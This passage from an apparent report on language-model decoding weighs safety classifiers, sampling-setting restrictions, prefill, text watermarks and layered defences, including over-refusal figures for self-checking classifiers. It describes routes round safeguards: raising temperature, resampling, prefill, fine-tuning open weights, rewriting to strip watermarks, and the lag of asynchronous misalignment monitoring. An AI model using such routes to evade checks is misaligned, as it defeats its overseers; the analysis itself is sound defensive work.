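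Early safety checks were crude, including one tested by Xu and colleagues in which the model classified its own answers as harmful or harmless. The check lowered Llama 2's MT-Bench score from 6.38 to 1.31 because it often misclassified harmless answers as harmful. It reduced Vicuna's helpfulness only slightly, but one type of jailbreak still succeeded 88% of the time. The check also made generation take 45% longer for Llama 2 and 18% longer for Vicuna.

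Commercial services now use separate classifiers, some of which check an answer while the model is still writing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5, released in June, runs safety classifiers on requests and during generation. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes separate classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. When one declines a request, the service reports the policy area, and the developer can send the request to another model.

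Checking partial text can stop a harmful answer early, but users may already have read the beginning. Holding back each passage until the classifier has checked it would prevent this, but would delay the answer. Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 checks had an independent 0.05% chance of wrongly stopping a harmless answer, about 1% of harmless answers would be stopped. The real figure would probably be lower, because successive checks cover much of the same text.

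When harmful answers are rare, most of the answers that even an accurate classifier stops are harmless. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is harmful, and the classifier stops 95% of harmful answers and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million answers, it would stop 950 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so 84% of the answers it stopped would be harmless.

Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of how often its classifiers are wrong. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that arrive before any output. In September it resumed charging for these refusals in three categories, including biology, where it measures "low volumes of false positives". Cybersecurity refusals of this kind remain free, which suggests that mistakes may be more common there, although the release notes give no rates. Customers still pay for answers that a classifier stops partway through, and for any second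 model they use as a fallback.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that since June its interface has been able to return moderation scores for both a request and the generated answer. Developers can then decide which scores are too high. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour and raises alerts, but this monitoring runs asynchronously. It may therefore detect a problem only after the model has acted, so it is better suited to limiting further harm than to preventing the first instance.

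### Control of the sampling settings

Companies that serve a model from their own computers can also stop users from changing its decoding settings, as Anthropic did for several models in 2026. According to its May release notes for Claude Opus 4.8, both that model and Opus 4.7, released in April, return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic applied the same restriction to Sonnet 5 in June. In October, it warned that code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 if it specifies any of these three settings.

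According to Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5 models accept a temperature setting only when reasoning is switched off, and the original GPT-5 models don't accept one at all. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer who tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 posted an error message stating that the model supports only the default value of 1. For GPT-5.4, the restriction also covers top-p and access to token probabilities. OpenAI says reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the same rule applies to them, they never accept a temperature setting.

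These documents don't present the restrictions as safety measures. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the settings and steer the model through the prompt instead, but gives no reason.

When a company fixes the decoding settings, users cannot raise the temperature to make refusals less reliable, and the company can test the model with the same decoder that its users get. But plain sampling at a fixed temperature of 1 can still produce harmful answers, and anyone can raise the chance of getting one by sending the same request many times.

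Haiku 5.5 also rejects prefill, a feature of Haiku 4.5 that let developers write the beginning of the model's reply. The guide again gives no reason. But Wang, Zhu and Cheng's test relies on supplying the start of an answer, which a user cannot do directly without prefill.

Developers also lose useful options, such as lowering the temperature to get more secure code. Outside researchers can no longer run the swap test, which needs a second decoder. Without token probabilities, they also can't measure memorised text directly.

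Intermediaries can hide the restriction. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, silently ignores these settings for Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A researcher who requested a temperature of zero through it could unknowingly publish sampled results as greedy decoding results.

### A watermark that depends on the sampler

Anthropic's text watermark is an example of a safeguard that relies on the decoder's settings. It helps people determine whether Claude was involved in writing a text, but it does not prevent harmful output. Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it introduced the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act, and that the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

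Sampling normally uses random numbers to choose between plausible words, such as "overcast" and "grey". The watermark replaces these random numbers with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the text fits the calculated numbers.

A simple scheme of this kind uses the key to calculate a number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate word, then picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. Averaged over many keys, each word is still chosen with probability p, but the chosen words tend to have high r. If two words are equally probable, the chosen word's r averages 0.67, compared with 0.5 for words in an unrelated text. Over 100 such choices, the difference is almost six times the standard error, which is large enough for reliable detection.

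If one word has a probability of 100%, it is chosen whatever its r is, and the average r falls back to 0.5. Factual statements and code therefore carry a weaker watermark, as Anthropic notes. Greedy decoding has the same effect on an entire text because it always picks the most probable word, regardless of the key.

Anthropic has been adding the watermark to older models. In November 2026, it announced in its release notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 now carries the watermark, but that it might be missing if a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives the same warning for six older models among the 19 it lists. It gives no such warning for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5, which restrict these settings. Restricting the settings would remove this weakness, although Anthropic does not give that as a reason for restricting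 them.

Even with fixed settings, a complete rewrite removes the mark, and a very short passage contains too few word choices for the mark to be detected. Anthropic also cautions that a mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

### When anyone can run the model

People who download a model's weights can leave out a reweighting method, an output classifier or a watermark, and set any temperature. Xu and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 in which changing the decoding settings alone bypassed the safety training of many open models.

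The developer of an open model chooses the weights it releases but not the decoding settings other people use, so testing with the recommended settings is not enough. The developer needs to know how the model behaves under greedy decoding, plain sampling and high temperatures, over many samples, and when someone else has written the start of its reply. If a safety behaviour depends on a special decoder, training the model to imitate that decoder before release would build the behaviour into the weights.

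Even this gives limited protection, because users can fine-tune the weights or mix the model's probabilities with those of its base version. Some information may be too dangerous to rely on refusal training, and it would be safer not to teach it to the model at all.

Open weights also give responsible users more options. A hospital or school that runs its own model can add a classifier or use a smaller model to guide it, even if it can't afford retraining. These safeguards protect the organisation's users, but a malicious user can still download the same weights and run them without the safeguards.

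### Training first or several layers?

The case for training first is that other safeguards leave the model's probabilities of writing harmful answers unchanged. A classifier can block these answers, but they will get through if it fails or someone removes it. Training reduces the number of harmful answers that other safeguards have to catch, and its effects remain if a company changes its decoder or the weights leak.

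The case for layering safety measures is that training always leaves some risk, which repeated attempts can expose. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 95% of samples, and an output check stops 90% of the remaining harmful answers. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attempts succeed. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 39%, compared with 99.4% with training alone.

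Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a prompt that disguises a harmful request may get past both the model and the check. If the check stopped only half of the harmful answers, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 92%. Layers are most useful when they rely on different evidence. For example, a classifier that is given only the answer isn't affected by the disguise in the prompt.

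Limiting the number of attempts addresses the problem more directly, but only the company that runs the model can do it. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let platforms identify which customer sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict or ban that customer without cutting off the whole platform.

Adding layers also increases false refusals. Three safeguards that each wrongly block a different 1% of harmless requests would block 3% in total. This is another reason to begin with training, because a model that rarely gives harmful answers can be paired with a classifier that intervenes only at high confidence. But training can itself cause many false refusals, as it did for the retrained models in Wang, Zhu and Cheng's study, so developers need to measure the combined system as well as each part.

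For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the evidence favours training supported by output checks and limits on repeated attempts. For open weights, safety depends almost entirely on training. In both cases, developers still need to find the cause of each particular fault. For example, retraining a language model won't correct a scorer that ranks bad answers above good ones, and a classifier that blocks garbled text won't repair the software that garbles it. The table shows where a remedy would act on the cause of each fault.

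| Fault | Main cause | Remedy that acts on the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wide or exact search returns an empty translation, but samples are good | Search for the mode | Decoder: use sampling or minimum Bayes risk decoding |
| Plain samples are empty more often than human text | Learned distribution | Weights: change the training or its data |
| Loops occur only at low temperatures | Decoder amplifies small learning errors | Decoder: raise the temperature. Weights: train against loops |
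| Loops persist at a temperature of 1 | Learned distribution | Weights: train against loops |
| The most common option in the data becomes almost universal in the output | Decoder favours probable outputs | Decoder: use plain sampling |
| The model prefers the wrong gender when the sentence states the right one | Learned distribution | Weights: retrain |
| Refusals fail only at high temperatures | Sampling settings | Provider: restrict the settings. Decoder: use refusal-gated decoding |
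| Plain samples include harmful answers | Learned distribution | Weights: deeper safety training, with an output check for what remains |
| Supposedly forgotten material appears in samples | Incomplete unlearning | Weights: unlearn the leaked samples too |
| Best-of-n selects bad answers | Faulty scorer | Scorer: correct it, or penalise unfamiliar answers |
| Text becomes garbled after a software update | Serving software | Software: correct the calculation |
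| A watermark is missing when users change the settings | Sampler and its settings | Provider: restrict the settings |
| Someone running an open model leaves out a safeguard | Control of the decoder | Weights: train the behaviour in before release, as far as possible |
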